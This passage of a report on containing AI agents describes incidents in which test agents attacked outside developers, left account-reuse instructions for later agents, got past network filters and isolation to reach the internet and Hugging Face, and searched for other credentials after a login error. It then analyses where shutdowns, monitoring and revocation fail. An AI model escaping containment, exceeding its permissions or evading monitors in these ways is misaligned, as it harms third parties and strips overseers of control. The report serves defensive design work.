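The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs were with Mythos 5. The rates were therefore 9 of 43 runs (21 percent) for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 (3 percent) for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Separate virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but later agents could still reach anything an earlier one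 had left on the public internet.

The virtual machines worked as intended, and no agent tried to break out of them. The limit on internet use was much weaker. AISI wanted the agents to use the internet to download tools, but it had not told them to use it only for that or to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had no network restrictions, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" once the filters were off too.

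AISI also made the task harder than it meant to, through a mistake in the prompt that in a number of runs led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. This explains part of the behaviour, but some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. It had some warning, because a week before the discovery it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

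The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed.

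The incident report does not establish whether a clear instruction would have prevented the attacks. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the test, it might not have applied a rule about real people. In simulations it published in September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Simulations are weak evidence about ordinary use, but this result gives little reason to rely on newer models to obey an unenforced limit.

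AISI's new rules mostly put the limits outside the model. Evaluators must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and network controls will restrict where agents can connect. Live monitoring will be able to block actions as they happen. AISI is also adding checks that a task can be solved by the intended route, which removes one reason for an agent to try another route. On 1 October, AISI reported that some of the security work was unfinished.

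### Agents told that they were offline

In other tests, the agents received false information about their limits. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The testing firm Irregular made the same mistake with OpenAI's models. OpenAI reports that in one of these tests, the fictional target had the same name as a real internet domain. An agent following its instructions could therefore attack a stranger's website as if it were the simulated target.

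"You have no internet access" is more a description of a barrier the evaluators believed was there than a rule for an agent to follow. Trying to connect from inside the test environment would have shown them that it wasn't. TechSpot describes what are apparently the same Anthropic incidents as an escape in which agents hacked three organisations. Calling them an escape implies that the remedy is a stronger barrier, whereas a misconfiguration calls for checking that a barrier exists.

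Anthropic has given METR, an independent research organisation, wide access to investigate these incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. Few other agent incidents have had an outside investigator with that much access.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment cut off from the internet. The models got around the controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to 日本時事新聞, most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

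Agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied software components. The service also gave them a route to the internet. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response.

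OpenAI then stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, in the first restart, engineers restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each job to decide whether it could safely resume. By 18 August, many jobs were still waiting for stronger isolation. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

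Under the procedure in the same document, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous.

### What triggered the September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run was working on a search task. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) explains that its web traffic should have gone to a stored copy of the web. But the agent found a gap in the network filter and asked a public chatbot a question.

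Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and that the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run should have ended within about 45 minutes of the agent reaching the chatbot. It continued for up to 168 minutes after that point (15 + 3 + 150). Staff may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, or the alert may not have had the highest priority.

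In its safety case, the evidence-based argument that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. But detection limits harm only if something then stops the agent, and stopping it took far longer than detecting it.

The immediate consequences were small compared with those of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use of them with tools. One reason was that this was a second failure of the same kind. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements OpenAI made after July had been insufficient.

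News reports also connected the pause with other incidents. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing agents' unexpected behaviour on US government websites over the summer. Those disclosures may have added pressure, but OpenAI attributed the pause to the gap in the filter in its incident report. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but other runs probably continued for some of those 11 days, because IANS quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest.

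### Conditions for resuming

OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause. It had to verify that the gap was closed and complete further red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anyone with access can check the first condition by retrying the connection that worked in September. The second is harder to judge because testers could always look for more gaps, and OpenAI itself decides when they have done enough.

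OpenAI started a fresh training run with additional alignment measures instead of resuming the affected model, TechSpot reports. This was expensive but sensible, since reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that helps a model score well. A model that had answered a question by getting around a filter might have learned to search for similar gaps, and closing this one would not have removed that tendency.

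For the other runs, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, so that a mistake in one would no longer be enough to let an agent out. Its November report, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, treats training without an internet connection as the responsible way to develop its most advanced models. According to 日本時事新聞, three barriers now surround each job:

- a sandbox that limits what the model may do;
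- a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer underneath;
- a network boundary that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet.

The September run was also supposed to be offline, so the rule did not change much. The number of things that must go wrong before an agent can break it did change.

OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack these barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, lists what the models found, including ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways for isolated tasks to communicate. These findings make the red-teaming more credible than a report of no flaws would have. They also make it likely that other gaps remain, which is presumably why the testing continues. The same day, OpenAI said that it had resumed training and disclosed a flaw in widely used software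 (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause had ended about three weeks before that announcement.

During the pause, OpenAI also argued more generally, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The paper calls full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review decisions about continuing such runs, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Condon reports that the company expects to pause again as new problems emerge.

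### Halting a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop any research job that runs a model. Once somebody decides to intervene, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. The system halts the job in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function or the agent disobeys an order to stop.

The delay occurs because the infrastructure briefly stores the result of each permission check and reuses it to save time, so a job can continue until the stored permission expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero, according to 日本時事新聞. If Control Room itself fails, the output of frontier models in research also stops, so agents are not left running with no way to halt them.

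The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours. If an alert took 15 minutes and staff used their full 30 minutes to assess it, the halt would account for little more than 1 percent of the total time. An automatic stop avoids the wait for a decision, and OpenAI says a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. But the shutdown that failed in September was also automatic, so OpenAI has to know that the new one works before it is needed.

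OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. If each made a tool call every five seconds, a rate invented for illustration, they would make 70,000 calls in the 35 seconds before the halt took effect. Stopping the model's output prevents further calls, but it can't recall a message that an agent has already sent. A program that the agent has started may also keep running, because it no longer needs the model.

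### Moving a model from research to staff use

OpenAI's barriers are strongest during research because, as the company accepts in its November report, alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. When OpenAI later lets its staff use a new model for everyday work, the model leaves the isolated environment and can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a large change in risk.

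A safety review has to come first. 日本時事新聞 reports that the tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replay records of earlier coding work to see how the model tends to behave. Staff who use the model in Codex must generally turn on Auto-review, and OpenAI monitors everything the model produces, especially for attempts to send confidential data out.

These preconditions concern the model more than the job it is about to do. A model that passes can still encounter a situation the tests did not include, and by then it has access to the systems OpenAI most needs to protect. The company accepts this risk partly because it learns from staff use before deciding on a public release, after which far more people will give the model tasks that nobody at OpenAI has tried.

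## Which robot safety rules work for software agents

Most of the robot rules have a useful software version, but few work unchanged. A robot arm can't turn its own key or start a second arm in another building, so the rules don't need to cover either case.

| Robot rule | Form for an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The mode selector is outside the safeguarded space | The agent can't reach the controls that set its permissions | Transfers with changes |
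| Selecting a mode doesn't start motion | Changing permissions doesn't start or approve any work | Transfers |
| A stopped robot doesn't restart by itself | Only a person restores wider permissions after a stop | Transfers |
| The robot moves only while a person holds the enabling device | Permission lapses unless something outside the agent renews it | Transfers with changes |
| Workers lock out the energy, then try to start the machine | Staff revoke the agent's credentials, then attempt a call | Transfers with changes |
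| Each worker has a personal lock | Each person places a hold that only they normally release | Transfers with changes |
| The arm moves slowly near people | The agent makes fewer calls per minute | Does not transfer |

Robot engineers can also follow a finished standard, which agent developers don't yet have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how to identify agents and control their access, which is one part of the problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how organisations should revoke an agent's keys, and how to limit its access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They list existing standards that might help but don't recommend a design.

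The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST notes that many of the problems that came up are ones identity systems have had for decades. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence), was still inviting comments in November 2026. Most of the evidence on individual rules therefore comes from research prototypes, which can show that a mechanism works but not how often anyone would need it.

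### A selector the agent cannot reach

A robot's mode selector is outside the fence so that nobody can choose automatic mode while standing beside the arm. An agent's selector also has to be out of the agent's reach, because the agent can edit files and run commands on the computer that stores its permissions.

Claude Code partly keeps the mode selector out of the agent's reach. It ignores requests in chat to change the mode, and it protects the files that hold its settings. But according to Anthropic, when the agent asks to change a file in `.claude`, one of the possible answers lets it edit its own settings for the rest of the session. A developer who picks that answer to avoid further prompts gives the agent access to the selector. In a session started with the stricter `--restricted` flag, the classifier can't approve changes to protected files, and nobody can enter bypassPermissions.

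Suppose that the overnight developer doesn't want the agent to delete database records. She can set that limit in three places:

1. **In the conversation.** The model may misread the limit, or compaction may remove it.
2. **In a deny rule.** The host enforces the rule whatever the model decides, but a differently worded command may get through.
3. **In the database.** She gives the agent an account that can read and add records but not delete them. The database then rejects the deletion however the agent words it, and also if a forgotten script sends it.

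The third is the strongest, provided the agent can't find a more powerful account. An agent at Anthropic once searched configuration files for other credentials after a login error, so the developer also has to remove any such credentials from the computer.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) objects to today's agent credentials partly because they rely on controls that the agent "can be talked out of". It proposes keeping each key in hardware and having a person sign a mandate that limits what the agent may do with it. Under this design, an attacker who misleads the agent could not extract the key but could still get the agent to misuse it within the mandate.

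Monitoring can also run outside the agent's reach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Sentry, an NVIDIA hardware design that monitors agents from a separate system. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. That speed helps only if Sentry detects the attempt, and it does not address harm inside the boundary.

### Choosing a mode without starting work

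On a robot, the selector changes the mode and a separate command starts the program. Agents can follow the same rule without new technology. Claude Code departs from it in two places. Approving a plan also starts the editing, and one answer to a permission prompt both approves a command and switches the session to auto mode. If these steps were separate, the developer could check what the agent can access before it acts.

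However, an agent may still be working when somebody changes its mode. Say the developer approves a database change at 6:58 p.m., and the request waits in a queue. At 7:00 she switches the agent to narrower permissions for the night. At 7:03 the request reaches the database with its 6:58 approval still valid.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a numbering system that would catch this. Each agent has a number, called an authority epoch, that changes whenever its authority changes. If the request carries the afternoon's number, the database can reject it just before making the requested change. This works only if the database can check the number at that moment, and Shajari tested an implementation in only one domain.

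### No automatic return after a stop

An agent might stop because it lost its network connection or because the classifier blocked several actions in a row. Its wider permissions should not return automatically when the connection comes back or the next action looks harmless. A person has to restore them, just as a person resets a robot after a protective stop.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, has a feature similar to the relay that keeps a machine off after a power cut. When somebody restarts an agent's sandbox, OpenShell issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Claude Code is less strict. After repeated blocks have paused auto mode, approving one action also turns auto mode back on, even if the developer was thinking only about that action.

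An agent can sometimes resume work automatically after an interruption. After a ten-second network failure, for example, it could go back to reading files without waiting until morning for a person to restart it, as long as its permissions don't widen. European machinery law similarly lets a machine restart by itself if this doesn't create a hazard.

The rule also assumes that the stop halted everything. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in six open-source frameworks for building agents. The tests used small programs without an AI model, so the results depend only on the frameworks. An agent can request several actions in one step. Five of the six frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause applied only to that action's branch of the work, and another action in the same step ran before the person could reject anything.

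Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, one of the frameworks. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. With live AI models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so this did not happen. Khan leaves open whether the behaviour is a bug or deliberate, but a person who clicks "reject" could easily not realise that these actions have already run.

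Some actions also finished after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. When an agent resumed after an approval pause, both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph reran an action that had finished before the pause, so a payment could go out twice.

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action with an outside effect must pass through. It holds actions during a pause, blocks those a person has rejected, and recognises repeats. In the tests it blocked every violation found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond per change. But it works only if no action can bypass it. The safety rail in the 1984 accident had a similar weakness, because people could walk in through the gap at its end.

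### Permission that lapses unless renewed

A robot in manual mode stops when the person holding the enabling device lets go, so nobody has to send a stop command. An agent's permission can work the same way if it expires unless renewed.

An agent usually proves its permission to a service with a token, a string of characters that the service accepts until a set expiry time. Many tokens follow OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting access. To save time, a service may confirm only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, without checking with the issuing server whether anyone has revoked it.

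Suppose someone withdraws the overnight agent's permission at 2:05 a.m., when its one-hour token has 55 minutes left. If the service doesn't check for revocation and the agent makes one call every two seconds, the agent can still make 3,300 ÷ 2 = 1,650 calls before the token expires. With a lease, a permission that lasts five minutes at a time, it could make at most 300 ÷ 2 = 150.

| Arrangement | Longest delay after withdrawal | Calls still possible |
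|---|---|---|
| One-hour token with 55 minutes left | 55 minutes | 1,650 |
| Five-minute lease | 5 minutes | 150 |
| Heartbeats, with the settings described below | 40 seconds | 20 |
| Service checks every call with the issuer | Time for the issuer to record the withdrawal | Normally none after that |

The figure of 150 is for a withdrawal just after a renewal. If withdrawals come at random times, the average is 75. Checking every call looks best, but it adds a delay to each one, and if the issuer is unreachable, the service must either block all work or accept tokens it can't check.

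An agent can do a lot of damage even in 150 calls, and one call is enough to delete a database. A lease limits how long the agent can continue after somebody notices a problem, while its account's permissions limit how much harm each call can do.

Time limits also work poorly for agents, which can take many actions in a few seconds. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting the number of operations as well. A limit of 100 operations holds whether the agent takes an hour or three seconds to reach it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a token can outlast its task or expire partway through. A lease should therefore end when the task does, even if it has minutes left.

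A lease offers little protection if the agent can renew it. A program that the agent can't control has to renew it, and that program needs conditions for refusing. Overnight, for example, it might renew the lease only while monitoring works, nobody has objected and the agreed finishing time hasn't passed.

Heartbeats shorten the delay further. A heartbeat is a small signed message that one program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, uses heartbeats to control groups of agents in which a parent agent directs others:

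1. The parent signs a new heartbeat every 10 seconds.
2. Each agent below it attaches a recent heartbeat to every request.
3. The service checks the signature and uses its own clock to check the heartbeat's age. It doesn't need to contact anyone.
4. If the heartbeat is more than 30 seconds old, the service rejects the request.

When somebody shuts down the parent, the other agents lose access within a time W:

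W ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

W_max is the maximum age the service accepts, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the error between the clocks. If W_max is 30 seconds, Δh is 10 seconds and ε is zero, the limit is 40 seconds.

In one experiment, Deochake shut down the parent of five working agents. With one-hour OAuth tokens, the agents made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended, when their tokens still had 3,555 seconds left. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 calls in the full hour. With heartbeats and a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In another test, an agent told to ignore authentication errors and carry on made ten calls, all of which failed.

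The method can also stop agents that should be working. In a simulation that lost 10 percent of heartbeats, the service wrongly rejected 0.15 percent of requests. Accepting older heartbeats reduces these errors but lengthens the delay before the service starts rejecting requests after a real shutdown. A slow clock at the service also lengthens that delay. An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats until somebody tells the services to stop accepting that key.

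Software can copy the enabling device's rule that permission lapses when a signal stops, but the signal no longer proves that a person is paying attention. A hand on the switch shows that a person is there and can let go. Deochake's heartbeat shows that the parent agent is running, even if the parent is causing the trouble, so somebody or something else has to notice the problem and shut it down. A person can't replace the heartbeat by pressing a button every 40 seconds all night, and one who tried would soon press it by reflex.

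### Revoking credentials and testing the result

Setting an agent's status to "paused" is like locking a robot's start button, because both work only if the control program behaves correctly. Revoking the agent's credentials is closer to opening the main disconnect switch. But unlike a robot's switches, which are few and in known places, copies of an agent's credentials can be in many places, and a revocation takes time to reach them all.

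Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. A message about it joins a queue.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. Every gateway applies it. A gateway is a program that checks an agent's calls before they reach a tool.
6. No call that the revocation should have blocked has any effect.

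One experiment used a system with eight gateways, four under each of two receivers, and cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation as usual. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 went to its gateways, which still accepted all of them, and every one of those calls changed a file or a database. The same thing happened in all 30 rounds and in a full repeat of the experiment.

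Liu and colleagues chose which gateways to cut off, so the resulting 49.78 percent doesn't estimate how often revocation fails. The experiment does show that a system can report "revocation received" while half of it is still open. They also ran the experiment with an AI agent that could choose its next step. All 31 of the agent's later calls failed when the revocation reached every gateway, but when it reached only the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls and 145 changes. Liu and colleagues note that, according to the OAuth revocation standard, some servers may receive notice of a revocation later than others.

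The last step in locking out a machine is trying to start it, to confirm that it won't start. The equivalent for a software agent is to try a call with its old credential after revoking its permission. The tester should use the call to make a harmless change to a test record, and repeat it through every gateway. The test shows that the revocation worked only if the same call succeeded beforehand and now fails for lack of permission. A call that fails because the network is down doesn't show this, just as a robot that won't start while its gate is open may not be locked out. Even a correct test covers only the gateways the tester knows about.

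A failed call also doesn't rule out work that the agent has already handed off. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a queue accepts a job before the agent is cancelled, and another computer runs it after the token has been revoked and the agent's process has ended. The queued job is like compressed air left in a robot's hose after somebody closes the valve. Just as staff have to release that air, they have to find and clear queued jobs, scheduled tasks and any credentials that the agent passed on.

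In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, an already scheduled action still went through after cancelling alone or retiring the authorisation alone. The system blocked it only when the service that would carry it out was also set to reject the old authorisation. Their method reports "indeterminate" if evidence is missing and never treats a timeout as success. If an outside service offers no way to inspect or block its pending work, nobody can prove that the agent's work there has stopped.

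Credentials that agents pass to one another are the least settled part. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revoking them a "largely unsolved" problem when services check tokens without contacting the issuer. It points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol for reporting security events such as revocations in near real time. Liu and colleagues used an implementation of that framework, so faster messages don't remove the need for a test at the end.

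### One hold per person

Suppose an on-call engineer revokes an agent's access overnight and starts investigating. In the morning, a developer sees that the agent is idle and gives it a new credential. Revoking access stopped the agent, but nothing prevented the developer from restoring that access, much as a co-worker can restart a robot while someone is still inside its cell.

A hold would prevent this. Each person who needs the agent to stay stopped adds a hold in their own name, and the credential server issues no credentials to that agent until every hold is removed. At a handover, the incoming person adds a hold before the outgoing one removes theirs. Each hold must also carry a real person's name, which relates to Booth and colleagues' question about how to link an agent's identity to a person's.

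Two details of the lock rules have to change for software agents. If a worker goes home without removing a lock, the employer checks that they have left the building before removing it, because the lock protects the worker's body. An engineer's hold may protect data, which can still be at risk after the engineer leaves, so whoever removes an abandoned hold has to check why it was placed. Anyone who can place a hold can stop the work, so an organisation with thousands of staff also has to decide who may place one.

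Zhu and Wang's method does the reverse when two people have separately authorised the same agent. If one authorisation ends, the agent can continue under the other, after a fresh check that the remaining one is sufficient by itself. This makes sense when someone leaves a project and their colleague still needs the agent, but it would be wrong when someone has stopped the agent because it is dangerous. A system therefore needs ways both to withdraw one person's permission and to place a hold that overrides everyone's.

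None of these studies tests personal holds on agents. The case for them depends on experience with lockout and on how easily the 7:30 restart could happen.

### The overnight agent, state by state

The diagram applies these rules to the developer who leaves an agent working on her software project.

```
              select              start
Attended ------------> Ready ------------> Running
    ^                                         |
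    |       review                            | any stop
    +------------------ Stopped <-------------+

Any state ---- hold ----> Held ---- last release ----> Attended
```

In the Attended state, the developer is present and approves the agent's actions. In Ready, the agent has its night permissions but isn't working. The agent can't return directly to Running from Stopped or Held.

| Transition | Trigger | What must be true first | What carries over |
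|---|---|---|---|
| Attended to Ready | The developer | She has tested a backup, removed live passwords and ended leftover processes | The project files, but none of the afternoon's allow rules |
| Ready to Running | The developer, with a separate command | Monitoring works and nobody has a hold | A limited database account on a five-minute lease |
| Running to Stopped | The end of the task, a lapsed lease, three refusals in a row, or 6 a.m. | Nothing | A record of finished and uncertain actions |
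| Stopped to Attended | The developer | She has read the record | The project files, but no night credentials |
| Any state to Held | The developer or the on-call engineer | Nothing | Each hold and the reason for it |
| Held to Attended | The last person to release a hold | A test call has failed and nobody has found queued work | The record, with new credentials |

If a condition for entering a state with wider permissions isn't met, the agent stays in its current state. The transitions to Stopped and Held have no conditions, so an unmet condition can't delay them.

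At 7 p.m. the developer selects the night permissions, checks them and starts the agent. At 2 a.m. a test fails because of old records, and the agent sends a command to delete them. The database rejects the command because the night account isn't allowed to delete records. The agent tries two other commands, and the database rejects those too. The third rejection, at 2:05, moves the agent to Stopped, and the renewal program stops renewing the agent's lease.

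A script that the agent started earlier is still running under the same account. It could make up to 150 more calls by 2:10, but none of them can delete a record. The on-call engineer gets an alert and looks at it at 2:20. He can't tell whether anything else is active, so he places a hold and makes a test call, which fails as it should.

When the developer arrives at 7:30, she can't restart the agent. The engineer explains what he found, she adds her own hold, and he removes his. She reads the record, decides the old records are worth keeping, and changes the test instead. She has lost at most about four hours of work, since the agent would have stopped at 6 a.m. anyway, but she still has the records, and keeping them didn't depend on anyone making a good decision at 2 a.m.

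### Where the comparison breaks down

The most basic difference between robots and software agents is that an agent can look for ways around a safeguard. Engineers can give a robot's safety circuit a failure rate, such as one dangerous failure in 258 years, because a relay's failures don't depend on what the robot is trying to do. An agent that meets a barrier may try other routes until one works, as OpenAI's agent did when it found a gap in a network filter. A barrier that fails for one request in a million may be unreliable if the agent can find that request. Designers therefore have to test agent safeguards by attacking them, even if they have calculated a failure rate.

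An agent can also start other agents. Deochake's method can cut them all off if they depend on the same parent. In a group of 49 agents on four levels, shutting down the top one cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. But access can spread in other ways. In the British cyber test, an earlier agent left instructions on the public internet for using certain accounts, and later agents used them. No parent's heartbeat would have affected those accounts.

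Copies of an agent can also jointly exceed a limit that each of them obeys. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Checking each purchase separately would allow both. A shared count prevents this because one agent must reserve the only purchase before making it, which leaves none for the other.

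Software agents can also affect people far away. A robot can hurt only people within its reach, so a fence can protect them, and the person pressing reset can look to see whether anyone is inside. Someone restarting an agent with internet access can't see everyone it might affect, such as a software maintainer in another country who doesn't know it exists. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* that as agents move from one organisation's systems to shared platforms and then to the open internet, that organisation becomes less able to apply the necessary controls. Restricting an agent to a short list of permitted network addresses can work somewhat like a fence, but it removes much of what makes the agent useful.

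The slow-speed rule for robots fails with software agents for a related reason. A person beside an arm moving at 250 mm/s can see it coming and step away. Limiting an agent's calls per minute doesn't give anyone time to react if nobody is watching, and a single call can delete just as much with the limit as without it. Delaying the effect of a call would be more useful. If the database kept deleted records for 24 hours before erasing them, the developer could recover them in the morning.

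Finally, a sudden stop can leave an agent's work half done. If an agent is moving customer records between databases and is stopped after copying them all but deleting only some of the originals, some customers may be left with two accounts. Robots have a milder version of this problem, which is why a category 1 stop brings the arm to rest before cutting the power. Similarly, an agent's host could have an ordinary program finish or reverse the current change before the host revokes the agent's credentials. If staff suspect that the agent is doing harm, they should revoke the credentials at once, even if that leaves the work unfinished, as with a category 0 stop.

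Within one database, a transaction solves much of this, because the database makes either all of the changes or none. It is harder across several services. If a purchase request times out, the agent can't tell whether the shop received it, and a retry may buy a second item. An idempotency key, a unique label that the shop uses to recognise a repeated request, prevents this if the shop supports it. Some systems also define a compensating action for each step, such as a refund for a payment. But *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that no such action can undo a disclosure. Once the agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger, neither a rollback nor a hold will get it back.

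### A tired person or a classifier

These rules leave the important decisions to a person, who may choose less well than a machine would. In Anthropic's test, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped almost nine in ten. An engineer just woken by a phone alert is unlikely to do better. On this view, Claude Code's fallback is backwards, because after repeated blocks it replaces the classifier with a person just when the agent's behaviour looks most suspicious.

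Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, which a person can supply. For example, if the agent keeps trying to write to an unfamiliar server, the developer may know that the server belongs to her own team. An alert person with relevant information judges well, even though a tired person facing dozens of prompts does not.

The objection is also stronger against approval prompts than against the robot rules. A stopped robot stays still until somebody is ready to look at it, so nobody has to decide immediately. The overnight agent can wait in the same way. Stopping only loses time, except where the stop itself does damage, as with the half-moved customer records.

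The simplest way to also combine people and classifiers would be to leave the classifier on while a person approves actions, so that each action needs approval from both. Anthropic's figures suggest that the person would add little protection beyond the classifier's, but that removing the classifier would let through a much larger number of dangerous commands.

Another option is to divide the decisions between the person and the model. Anthropic lets developers stay in auto mode and add rules that require a person for particular actions, such as sending code to a shared server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking too often leads to fatigue and broad "remember my approval" grants, while asking too rarely leaves old permissions in place, so the number of these rules matters. Yan's participants, who saw only 18 actions described in plain language, did at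 least as well as a model, so most people may be able to handle a few clear questions a day.

Letting a classifier restore an agent's wider permissions at 2:05 a.m. would make the restart depend on the same judgement that guarded the agent before the stop, including any blind spots. Claude Code's classifier also doesn't receive the output of the agent's commands, so it may not know that the records are real, whereas the developer can check the database in the morning. Waiting for the developer leaves the agent restricted for the rest of the night, so using a classifier instead will be tempting if classifiers keep improving.
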